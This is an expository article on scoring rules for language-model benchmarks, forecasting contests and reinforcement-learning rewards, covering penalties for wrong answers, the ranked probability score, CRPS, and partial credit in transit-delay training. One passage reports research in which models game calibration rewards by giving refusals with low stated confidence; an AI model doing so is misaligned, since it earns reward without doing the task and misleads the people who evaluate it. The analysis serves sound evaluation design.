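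They propose deducting marks for wrong answers and telling the model how many. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) if it answers, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which by its own formula sets the threshold at two thirds. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the same relation to calculate the threshold from the penalty, so a penalty of λ gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ).

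A grader who dislikes negative marks can instead give partial credit of *t* for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This only rescales the scores, so the threshold and the ranking of models on a fixed set of questions stay the same.

Several exams have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt them, because a separate test for made-up answers will have little effect if most leaderboards still reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that one model can adapt and do well at every threshold. When the threshold is hidden, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on the value the grader picked.

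On an ordered scale, the threshold applies to the expected mark, because a respondent can earn credit without being exactly right. Under the absolute-distance scheme for rents, "no change" is never more than two steps from the truth, so it always earns at least half a mark. If "I don't know" also earns half a mark, even a respondent who knows nothing has no reason to choose it. A designer who adds an abstention option to a distance-based scheme should therefore set its credit above the score that the safest answer guarantees.

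A model can sometimes earn reward by abstaining. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards that depend partly on how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Under some of these rewards, a model can gain by giving a reply certain to be marked wrong, such as a refusal, and stating low confidence in it. Abstention generally rose as accuracy fell, which the paper interprets as this kind of gaming.

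### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a penalty for wrong answers depends only on the model's final choice. Suppose two models each assign 40% probability to the correct option. One assigns 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", while the other assigns 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know". Burns considers the first model more dangerous, and designed the Distributional Correctness Score to distinguish them.

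The default score is the probability on the correct option minus the total on the wrong options, with the result multiplied by one minus the probability on "I don't know". The first model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19 and the second (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Putting all the probability on the right answer scores 1, on a wrong answer −1, and on "I don't know" 0. By default, a confident answer beats abstaining if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and users can move this threshold by changing the weights on right and wrong options.

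The score is not proper. A respondent who is 70% sure of one of two options expects 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16 for stating those probabilities, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 for claiming to be certain of it. More generally, a respondent who is more than 50% sure of an option should put everything on it, and one who isn't more than 50% sure of any option should put everything on "I don't know". Any mixture does worse. A model that learned to maximise the score would therefore always put everything on one option or on "I don't know", and its answers would no longer show the degrees of uncertainty that the score was designed to measure. The score would then give the same results as deducting a mark for each wrong answer.

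Burns says this is deliberate. Benchmark questions have fixed answers, so Burns thinks the aim should be trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities. But a respondent can be 70% sure of a fixed fact, and a user may need to know that. Treating "I don't know" as one more option with its own probability is also a problem. It can't be the correct answer, so no belief determines how much probability a respondent should honestly give it.

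The score could be useful for describing models not trained on it, but its results are hard to compare between tests. Burns applied it to six fairly small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks every model's average was negative, which he takes as a sign of a significant tendency to hallucinate. The number of options explains part of this. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0 with two options, −0.5 with four and −0.8 with ten. All the averages on COPA, PIQA and Winogrande, which have two options, were between −0.001 and 0.102, while those on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten, were between −0.615 and −0.346. A model can also pick the right option and score below zero if its probabilities are fairly flat, for example with 40% on the right option and 20% on each of three wrong ones.

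### Six marking schemes compared

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests how much the choice of scoring scheme changes the ranking of models. It applies six schemes from educational testing to 31 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA) and prompts that state how answers are marked. The table gives each scheme's marks for a four-option question and its rank correlation with plain accuracy on ARC, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order.

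| Scheme | Marks | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based marking | Low, medium or high confidence earns 1, 2 or 3 if right and 0, −2 or −6 if wrong | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Point allocation | A quadratic score for probabilities spread over the options | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 for succeeding on the first, second, third or fourth try | 0.86 |
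| Elimination | The share of wrong options ruled out, or 0 if the right one is ruled out | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 1/3 for each wrong option ruled out, −1 for the right one | 0.80 |
| Plain accuracy with a reworded prompt | 1 if right | 0.93 |

On ARC, negative marking changed the ranking of models no more than rewording the prompt did. Credit for abstaining could still affect rankings. With four options, a penalty of 1/3 puts the confidence threshold for answering at 25%, the same as the chance of guessing right, so a model that knows anything at all about a question should answer it. A threshold of 75% might well change the ranking more.

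Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15th to 24th on MMLU. Its accuracy was 86.7%, and the same answers would have scored about 0.82 under negative marking. It actually scored 0.77, so it probably abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly.

The other schemes reward different behaviour, so a designer should expect some of the change in rankings. Under confidence-based marking, a respondent should choose medium confidence when more than 67% sure of an answer and high confidence when more than 80% sure. Under answer until correct, they should try the options from most to least likely. Elimination rewards keeping a second option open unless the most likely option is more than twice as likely as the next. For example, if a respondent gives the four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, ruling out the two least likely has an expected score of 2/3 × 0.85 = 0.57,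 while ruling out all but the most likely has an expected score of 0.55.

GPT-5 ranked first under every scheme on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks, but some models' ranks changed a lot between schemes. GPT-5.2 ranked 18th on accuracy, 3rd on answer until correct and 22nd on elimination with a penalty. The stronger GPT models rarely abstained and readily changed an answer when told it was wrong, while Command-R+, an older open-weight model, often abstained.

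Some of the changes in rank probably reflect trouble with the answer format. On ARC, Llama 3.1 70B was right 88.5% of the time but scored exactly 0 on point allocation, and GLM-4.6 scored only 0.48 despite an accuracy of 96.6%. GLM-4.6's fall from 14th to 30th place accounts for about a third of the gap between the correlation of 0.86 and a perfect one. Ranks on ARC are also fragile because the top 23 models on accuracy were within three percentage points of each other, and sampling error on 1,000 questions is about half a percentage point for each model.

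Answer-until-correct scoring often agreed best with LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the model whose reply they prefer. For a subset of the models on ARC, its correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for plain accuracy. It uses much more input on hard questions with many options, because each new attempt repeats the question. On SuperGPQA, the median input rose from about 1,600 tokens to 46,000.

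## Scoring a full probability distribution: the ranked probability score and its rivals

A respondent who states a probability for every category does not have to choose between the mode, the median and the mean, but the grader needs a proper scoring rule. The best-known one for ordered scales is the ranked probability score (RPS), which treats the scale as a series of yes-or-no questions.

### One question for each cut point

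The five rents categories have four cut points between them. At each one, the question is whether the truth lies at or below the cut, and the respondent's cumulative probability is the answer. For the first rents belief (0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40), the cumulative probabilities are 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60. The RPS is the average squared gap between these and the right answers:

RPS = [(*F*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*F*₂ − *O*₂)² + (*F*₃ − *O*₃)² + (*F*₄ − *O*₄)²] / 4

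Here *F* is the stated cumulative probability at a cut, and *O* is 1 if the truth is at or below that cut and 0 if it is above. A scale with *K* categories has *K* − 1 cuts, and dividing by *K* − 1 keeps the score between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. If rents rise sharply, every *O* is 0, and the honest respondent scores (0.30² + 0.35² + 0.45² + 0.60²)/4 = 0.194.

Epstein proposed the score in 1969 for weather forecasts in ranked categories. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (Williamson, Almond and Mislevy, 2013) reprints his formula. It looks quite different from the RPS above and gives higher scores to better forecasts, but it simplifies to one minus that RPS. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) credits Murphy (1969) with showing that the score is strictly proper.

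The proof needs only one cut point. Suppose the respondent believes that the truth is at or below the cut with probability *F* but states *G*. The squared gap is (1 − *G*)² with probability *F* and *G*² with probability 1 − *F*, so its expected value is

*F*(1 − *G*)² + (1 − *F*)*G*² = (*G* − *F*)² + *F*(1 − *F*).

At every cut, the respondent can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if *G* equals *F*. Stating honest probabilities therefore minimises all the terms at once, and no other forecast does, because the cumulative probabilities determine the probability of each category.

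For a point answer, the RPS reduces to absolute distance. If a respondent is certain of one category, their cumulative probability jumps from 0 to 1 at that category. It differs from the truth only at the cuts between the answer and the correct category, and the squared gap at each of those cuts is 1. The score is therefore the number of steps divided by four, the same deduction as in the absolute-distance scheme. A grader who already uses that scheme can start accepting probabilities without changing the score of any point answer.

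| Stated forecast for rents | Expected RPS under the respondent's belief |
|---|---|
| Honest probabilities | **0.231** |
| 0.20 for every category | 0.250 |
| (0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05) | 0.303 |
| Certain of a small rise | 0.375 |
| Certain of no change | 0.400 |
| Certain of a large rise | 0.425 |

"Small rise" is the best single answer because it is the median, but reporting honest probabilities lowers the expected loss by more than a third. Concentrating probability in the middle of the scale may look cautious, but it scores worse than giving every category equal probability. The honest forecast scores only slightly better than the equal one because this belief is vague, so a benchmark would need many such questions to tell the two apart.

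### Numerical answers and samples

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the method to numbers by treating every possible value *z* as a cut point:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *O*(*z*))² d*z*

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. The score is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the truth, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. The first term alone would reward forecasters for putting all their probability on the median. The second term reduces the penalty for spread by enough that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe.

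The CRPS is measured in the same units as the answer, and for a single number it equals the absolute error, so graders can compare distributions directly with point answers. Under the lognormal belief about attendance, with a median of 100, reporting that full distribution gives an expected loss of 86 people, compared with 113 for reporting only the median.

Graders often have only a few samples from a forecast, for example from running a language model several times. If they apply the two-part formula to *N* random draws and include each draw's zero distance from itself in the average distance between draws, even a perfect forecaster's expected loss is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/*N*, or 10% with ten samples. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) therefore uses a "fair" version, which leaves out those zeros so that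 forecasts with different numbers of samples are comparable.

The fair version assumes that the samples are random draws. With two samples, the score is the distance from the true value to the nearer sample, or zero if the true value lies between them. A respondent who could choose the two values could therefore guarantee a perfect score on a question about attendance by answering zero and eight billion. To prevent this, the grader should draw the samples rather than ask the respondent to list them.

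### Three forecasts compared

The Brier score and the log score are also strictly proper, but they ignore the order of the categories. The Brier score is the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. It equals one minus the quadratic rule. The log score, sometimes called the ignorance score, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the category that occurred. The table compares the rules on three forecasts when category 3 occurs.

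| Forecast | RPS | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.025 | **0.20** | 0.51 |
| (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | **0.020** | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | 0.040 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

All three forecasts put 0.6 on the truth and 0.4 elsewhere. The second gets the best RPS because all its misplaced probability is one step from the truth. The first gets the best Brier score because squaring penalises two errors of 0.2 more than four errors of 0.1, wherever they lie. The log score is local: it depends only on the 0.6, so it is the same for all three.

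Scoring the total probability within one step of the truth is not proper, though it is a simpler way to reward near misses. It applies a tolerance band to a distribution. Under the first rents belief, reporting honest probabilities has an expected score of 0.475, while claiming to be certain of a small rise has an expected score of 0.65. Gneiting and Raftery point out the same flaw in a published weather score that adds up the probability near the observed value.

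### Should near misses count?

Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, observe that the scoring rules most people use ignore order, and construct families of strictly proper rules that account for it. Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, restate that work's definition of distance-sensitivity, which requires a rule to give a worse score to a forecast that is more distant from the truth. One forecast is more distant than another if the two differ and its cumulative probability is at least as high at every point below the truth and no higher at the truth or any point above it. In the table, the third forecast is more distant than the first, and the first is more distant than the second, so the RPS ranks them as the definition requires.

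Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, makes the practical case with medical images. Suppose a patient is in the mildest of three grades. One model puts 25% on that grade and 75% on the next, while another puts 25% on it and 75% on the most severe. The Brier and log scores penalise both equally, although the second model's likeliest diagnosis could have much worse consequences. The RPS is 0.28 for the first and 0.56 for the second. (The paper prints 1/8 and 1/4, which don't follow from its formula, but the ratio is right.)

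Galdran also trained a neural network to grade heart and eye images. He sorted its test predictions by each scoring rule, removed the worst, and measured how fast the quality of the remaining grades improved. Removing the predictions with the worst RPS helped more than removing those with the worst Brier or log scores. On the heart images, the summary figure was 14.76 for the RPS, 13.56 for the log score and 13.46 for the Brier score. But he measured quality by quadratic weighted kappa and an expected cost, both of which penalise distant errors more. This favoured the RPS, which does the same, so the test shows that the RPS agrees with such measures, not that users should prefer distance-sensitive measures.

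The RPS can also give a better score when an outcome the respondent thought less likely happens, which many people find odd. The rents respondent thinks a large rise is 40% likely and a small rise 15% likely, yet scores better if the small rise happens (0.144) than if the large one does (0.194). Outcomes near the median are close to most of the stated probability, so they produce good scores even if the respondent thought them unlikely. Haas and colleagues use this property to build a set of plausible categories, including every category whose RPS would fall below a threshold set on past cases. The resulting sets have no gaps and centre on the median. With a threshold of 0.20, the rents set would run from "no change" to "large rise", leaving out the large fall that the respondent thinks is 30% likely.

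Galdran makes the related objection that when the middle of three grades is correct, a forecast of (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) gets a better RPS than (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), 0.090 against 0.1025, even though it puts less probability on the correct grade. He proposes averaging the absolute gaps and squaring the result, which reverses the order. But the new rule is not proper, because a respondent who believes (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) has an expected loss of 0.186 for reporting that belief and only 0.150 for claiming to be certain of the middle grade. This rule came first in Galdran's tests on both sets of images, so success in those tests is no evidence that a rule rewards honesty.

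Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, entirely rejects the argument that a score should account for the distance between outcomes. He responds to a 2012 paper by Constantinou and Fenton that made the RPS popular for football. In one of their examples, the home team wins. One forecast gave 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. The first forecast also has a narrowly better RPS, but moving three percentage points from its draw to its away win would give the second the better score.

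Wheatcroft replies that one result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. If a home win had been certain, the RPS would still give the first forecast a better score because it put more probability on a draw, even though a draw could not happen. Some people defend that forecast as more useful for betting against an away win. Wheatcroft answers that anyone who wants to make that bet should score the yes-or-no forecast of an away win separately.

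### The football experiments

Wheatcroft ran two simulations to find which rule identifies a perfect forecaster soonest. The first used Constantinou and Fenton's five pairs of forecasts. In each simulated match, one forecast from the pair was randomly chosen as the true distribution. The perfect forecaster gave that forecast and a rival gave the other. The log score generally picked out the perfect forecaster most often. The RPS did worst on a pair whose forecasts differed only in how they split 40% between a draw and an away win. Extra matches improved its results little on that pair, while the Brier score did about as well as the log score.

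For the second simulation, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 real matches into probabilities. He took one match's probabilities as the truth, drew an outcome from them, and used the probabilities of a different but similar match as the rival forecast. When he limited the average difference between the two sets to less than 1 or 2.5 percentage points, the log score did best, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When he raised the limit to 5 or 10 points, the log score was still generally ahead, and the Brier score and the RPS were about level.

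These results provide little evidence about whether near misses matter, because statistical theory predicts them for any set of categories, ordered or not. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If exactly one forecaster is right, and each is equally likely to be, choosing the one with the higher likelihood succeeds at least as often as any other method. The first experiment meets these conditions, and the second nearly does.

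Wheatcroft leaves comparisons between imperfect forecasters to future work, but all real forecasters are imperfect. Suppose category 3 of 5 always occurs. A forecast of (0.19, 0, 0.62, 0, 0.19) does better than (0, 0.20, 0.60, 0.20, 0) on the log and Brier scores but worse on the RPS, where lower is better (0.036 against 0.020). Neither forecast is right, and which one is more useful depends on what people do with it.

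Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score for a yes-or-no question is equivalent to averaging the losses from many decisions, which differ in how serious one kind of mistake is relative to the other. The Brier score weights all these decisions equally, while the log score gives far more weight to those where one mistake is much worse than the other. The RPS is an average of Brier scores over the cut points, so it suits users who will act on whether the outcome passes some level, such as a council that has to help tenants if rents rise by more than a certain amount. The log score suits someone looking for the model closest to the truth, or someone whose decisions depend on small probabilities of disaster.

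The log score is also easy to interpret. With logarithms to base 2, a lead of 0.1 per question means the leading forecaster typically put about 1.07 times as much probability on what happened. With three or more categories, it is essentially the only proper rule that is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

### Choosing bins and weights

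Every cut point counts equally in the RPS, so the choice of categories decides which mistakes matter most. If a designer splits "large rise" into three categories, the rents scale has six cut points instead of four, and both new ones fall within the old "large rise" category. Errors about how large a rise will be then make up more of the score. Narrow bins cause a different problem for the Brier score, which gives no credit for probability in the bin next to the truth. Designers should put the cuts at levels where a user's decision would change, and fix them before they know any outcomes.

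They can also weight the cuts to account for unequal steps between categories. The rule stays strictly proper if each cut's squared gap is multiplied by a positive number fixed in advance, because the proof of propriety treats each cut separately. If "large" means about 10% and "small" about 2%, neighbouring categories are 8, 2, 2 and 8 percentage points apart. Weighting the squared gaps by these distances and adding them up, without dividing by four, gives an expected loss of 4.55 points for honest probabilities and 7.2 for certainty about a small rise. A point answer then loses exactly its distance from the truth in percentage points.

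*Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) does this for rainfall, with bin edges at 0 and 0.25 mm, then doubling up to 128 mm. It weights each bin by its width, so the widest bin counts 256 times as much as the narrowest. This weighting keeps the score close to a true CRPS in millimetres. Equal weights would make the difference between a dry day and a drizzle matter as much as the difference between heavy rain and a flood.

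Severity grades may have no such widths. Haas and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an ordinal scale has no natural distance between its grades, and Williamson and colleagues point out that Epstein's formula implies equal distances. Estimating the distances from data, as Katoch and colleagues propose, would measure how graders use the scale, which may differ from how much harm each error does. The weights are then a judgement about harm, and the designer should publish them.

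Weights are also the right way to emphasise extreme events. *Forecaster's Dilemma* recommends scoring every case, not just the extreme ones, with a proper weighted rule that puts more weight on the extreme part of the scale.

### Zeros and spikes

The log score is infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to what happens. The three forecasts in the table tie under this score when category 3 occurs, but a single outcome in category 1 would give the second an infinite penalty that no later result could offset. Under the RPS, the penalty for that outcome is 0.42 for the second forecast and 0.375 for the first. In Wheatcroft's simulation, a forecaster who wrongly treats home wins as certain can recover from one draw over more than 20 matches under the Brier score and the RPS, but never under the log score.

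This severity is appropriate when false certainty is dangerous, but a model may also write 0 because it rounded. A grader who quietly replaces zeros with 1% makes the rule slightly improper, because respondents can then move probability out of unlikely categories without penalty. It is better for the question to require at least 1% in every category, which limits the loss to 4.6 with natural logarithms.

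When forecasters give a smooth density but the answers can take only certain values, the log score rewards them for placing very tall, narrow peaks on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a forecasting challenge in 2005, and it could easily happen with quantities that people usually round. Scores based on cumulative probabilities, such as the CRPS, avoid this problem.

### Questions on different scales

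As with the interval score, large quantities dominate an average CRPS. To prevent this, designers can divide each question's loss by a typical size for that kind of quantity, as long as they choose the size without using the outcome. Dividing by the true answer changes which forecast is best, as it does with percentage error.

Dividing by the loss of a reference forecast can have the same effect, although it looks safer. Suppose the reference gives an event a 20% probability and a respondent believes it is 70% likely. If the grader divides the respondent's squared error by the reference's on the same question, the divisor is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Errors therefore count 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen, and the respondent gets the best expected score by stating about 13%.

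Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The distortion fades if the grader averages the model's loss and the reference's loss over many independent questions before dividing one by the other. Some of the strictly proper rules from Jose, Nau and Winkler avoid it by including the reference distribution in the rule itself. Subtracting the reference's loss instead of dividing by it also leaves the best answer unchanged.

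### How AI benchmarks do it

Some recent tests of language models already use these rules. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) scores models on four confidence labels, from low to very high, taken from climate assessments. It uses the RPS because the Brier and log scores treat all mistakes as equally wrong. It adds up the three squared gaps without dividing, so its scores run from 0 to 3. Dividing them by three makes them comparable with the version used here. The paper separately measures how spread out each model's probabilities are, since a model can be confident without being right.

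*OpenEstimate* (2025) asks models for distributions over real-world quantities. It reports their CRPS as a ratio to that of a statistical baseline built from small samples, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The baseline's loss is averaged over all the quantities, which avoids the worst of the problem with ratios. The benchmark presents the CRPS as its measure of calibration, but the score also depends on how informative a forecast is. A model that gives wide, perfectly calibrated distributions can have a worse CRPS than one whose distributions are slightly overconfident but much more informative. A separate check of how often the truth falls below each stated quantile would show which model is better calibrated.

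*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) presents TimesX, a benchmark that combines numerical series with text. Its main measure is a scaled absolute error, because most of the methods based on language models give point forecasts. As a supplementary measure, the paper calculates the CRPS by running each method ten times and treating the runs as samples. All three language models had better CRPS results than all three specialised forecasting models, which see only the numbers. The paper suggests that the text helps language models spread probability over several plausible futures. But the language models also led on absolute error, so better central estimates could explain the result equally well. The spread of the ten runs also depends on the sampling settings, so it may not match the probabilities a model would give if asked.

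TimesX combines the CRPS of different variables with a geometric mean so that variables on large scales don't dominate. Combining scores from single questions this way would make the scoring rule improper. On the rents scale, one certain and correct answer has an RPS of 0, which makes the geometric mean 0 however bad the other answers are. Averaging over many cases within each variable before taking the geometric mean greatly reduces the problem.

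*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) describes a more elaborate rule used by CiK, another benchmark that pairs numbers with text. The rule scales the CRPS, gives extra weight to the part of the forecast that the text bears on, and adds a penalty if sampled forecasts break a limit stated in the task. An honest forecaster who accepts the limit never incurs that penalty. The rule also caps the loss on each case at 5 so that one disastrous forecast can't dominate the average. But a forecaster who expects to reach the cap has no reason to reduce the error unless they can bring the loss below 5. If many cases reach the cap, the benchmark should report how many.

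### When only the winner counts

A proper rule rewards honesty in respondents who want the best expected score. Contestants may care only about coming first, and then honesty is no longer guaranteed to be their best strategy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report those probabilities, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, so she believes that exaggerating raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

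Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed this incentive in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. They found that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, and that this can make well-calibrated forecasts look overconfident. The incentive also affects real contests. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

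The best forecaster may have no chance of winning without exaggerating. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice never wins.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that even a large number of questions may not solve this, because a clear leader has the opposite incentive. Suppose one forecaster knows that each question has an answer that is 90% likely, while all the rivals say 50% throughout. Under the quadratic score, an honest leader wins if the likelier answer comes up on more than 70% of the questions. If the leader says 70% instead of 90%, more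 than 60% is enough.

With 11 questions, this raises the leader's chance of winning from 98.1% to 99.7%. The gain shrinks as questions are added, but reporting 70% still wins whenever honest reporting would, and in some other cases. The organiser would then publish probabilities that are 20 points too low, although a real contestant might not bother to pursue the advantage. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

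Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it uses chance to pick the winner. They propose awarding one point per question by lottery, with better odds for forecasters who scored above the average of the others. The forecaster with the most points wins. Honesty is then the best strategy if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the rest.

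The lottery is very noisy. If one of 100 forecasters is always certain and right and the other 99 are always certain and wrong, the one who is right gets each point only 2% of the time. Frongillo and colleagues note that, with 100 entrants, the original guarantee of finding a forecaster close to the best required on the order of a million yes-or-no questions, while the basketball contest had the equivalent of 2,278. They tighten that guarantee and propose another method, which also picks the winner at random but with odds that depend smoothly on total scores. Forecasters then hurt their chances if they submit an entry too far from their beliefs, and the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants, as it would if everyone were honest.

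Related questions remain difficult, because one surprising result can change a forecaster's view of all the other questions. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that letting forecasters see each result before they predict the next eases the problem, since they can update their views. Organisers who don't need a single winner can reward everyone. Raja and colleagues propose a market that pays each forecaster according to their accuracy relative to the others and how much they improve the buyer's own forecast.

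## Partial credit as a reward in training

Reinforcement learning compares answers with one another, as a forecasting contest does, but all the answers come from one model. In a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model answers each question several times, and each answer is called a rollout. Training then makes the rollouts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

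If every rollout in a group gets the same score, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens often on hard questions under exact-match marking. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being right, all rollouts in a group of eight will score zero 92% of the time. Partial credit scores near misses higher than wild guesses, so the model can learn even from a group with no right answer.

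Training updates favour the best-scoring answer, even when it is not the honest one. Trainers usually know only one outcome per question, so the share of similar questions that end in each outcome takes the place of the model's believed probability of that outcome.

### Predicting transit delays

In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) trained language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict how long disruptions to New York's public transport would last. The models read short service alerts, such as a notice that trains are running late because of a signal problem. Of the 21,092 incidents in the data, half lasted 13 minutes or less, but the mean was 42.6 minutes because some lasted many hours.

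The researchers compared three rewards. In the formulas, *e* is the error in minutes and δ is the tolerance:

- Absolute error: −*e*
- All-or-nothing band: 1 if *e* is less than δ, otherwise 0
- Shaped band: 1 − (*e*/δ)^α if *e* is less than δ, otherwise 0

The exponent α sets how the shaped reward falls as the error grows inside the band. With a tolerance of 10 minutes, a guess that is off by 5 minutes earns 0.29 if α is 0.5, 0.50 if α is 1 and 0.75 if α is 2. As α grows, the shaped band approaches the all-or-nothing one.

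The next table compares two of the trained models with simpler methods. The best regressor is a support vector machine, a standard statistical method that penalises errors beyond a small margin in proportion to their size.

| Method | Mean absolute error (minutes) | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 | Within 30 | Within 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, shaped band (δ = 10, α = 2) | 39.85 | **47.1%** | 60.1% | 79.1% | 86.8% |
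| Qwen2.5 7B, shaped band (δ = 30, α = 1) | 38.48 | 43.1% | **63.7%** | 80.7% | 87.6% |
| Best regressor | **30.93** | 34.9% | 56.3% | **81.3%** | 89.9% |
| Mean for the type of incident | 41.72 | 22.6% | 43.0% | 69.2% | 79.3% |
| Overall mean every time | 50.59 | 3.1% | 7.4% | 37.6% | **91.4%** |

The trained models' guesses fall within 5 minutes of the true duration much more often than the regressor's, but their average error is 8 to 9 minutes worse. The rewards explain much of this. With a 10-minute tolerance, guesses of 15 and 150 minutes both earn zero if the incident lasts 180 minutes, so raising a guess to allow for a small chance of a very long delay doesn't increase the expected reward. The guess with the highest expected reward is where the likely durations are most concentrated, which is usually below the median, the guess that minimises expected absolute error.

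The last row shows how little a wide tolerance can measure. Someone who always answers about 43 minutes is within 60 minutes of the true duration for any incident shorter than about 103 minutes. That constant guess beats every other method in the table at the 60-minute tolerance, although it is within 5 minutes only 3.1% of the time.

Predicting the mean for each type of incident does worse than the constant at 60 minutes. Incidents with external causes, such as police activity or debris on the track, lasted 91 minutes on average but had a median of 22, so a guess of 91 is more than 60 minutes too high for over half of them.

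### Changing the width and the shape

Fang and colleagues also varied the tolerance and the exponent for Llama. They report percentage changes from the first row, and the table shows these converted to levels.

| Tolerance δ | Exponent α | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Mean absolute error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 47.1% | 60.1% | 39.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 45.4% | 63.1% | 38.3 |
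| 10 | 0.5 | 43.6% | 62.0% | 36.2 |
| 30 | 2 | 41.8% | 62.2% | 38.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 41.6% | 63.1% | 38.2 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 36.2 |

Widening the tolerance from 10 to 30 minutes lowers accuracy within 5 minutes by about five points and reduces the average error by about a minute. This is expected given the incentives, because the wider band makes moderately long delays count more toward the model's reward.

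A lower exponent α led to fewer answers within 5 minutes of the correct one, which is harder to explain. With a 10-minute tolerance, an answer one minute out loses 32% of the reward if α is 0.5 but only 1% if α is 2, so the lower exponent should encourage precise answers. Perhaps the models had not settled on their best answers after only 100 training steps.

For Qwen, the researchers compared all three types of reward, with a 30-minute tolerance for both bands.

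| Reward | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Mean absolute error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped band (α = 1) | 43.1% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 38.5 |
| Absolute error | 41.9% | 61.1% | 79.9% | 39.4 |
| All-or-nothing band | 38.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 40.6 |

Incentives partly explain the all-or-nothing band's poor result. A model that expects an incident to last about 10 minutes can answer 30 and earn full credit for anything up to an hour, so it has no reason to be more precise. But this doesn't explain why fewer of the model's answers fell within 30 minutes of the true duration, since those were the answers that earned the reward. Fang and colleagues found that accuracy fell late in training in several runs with this reward, so the learning itself seems to have been unstable.

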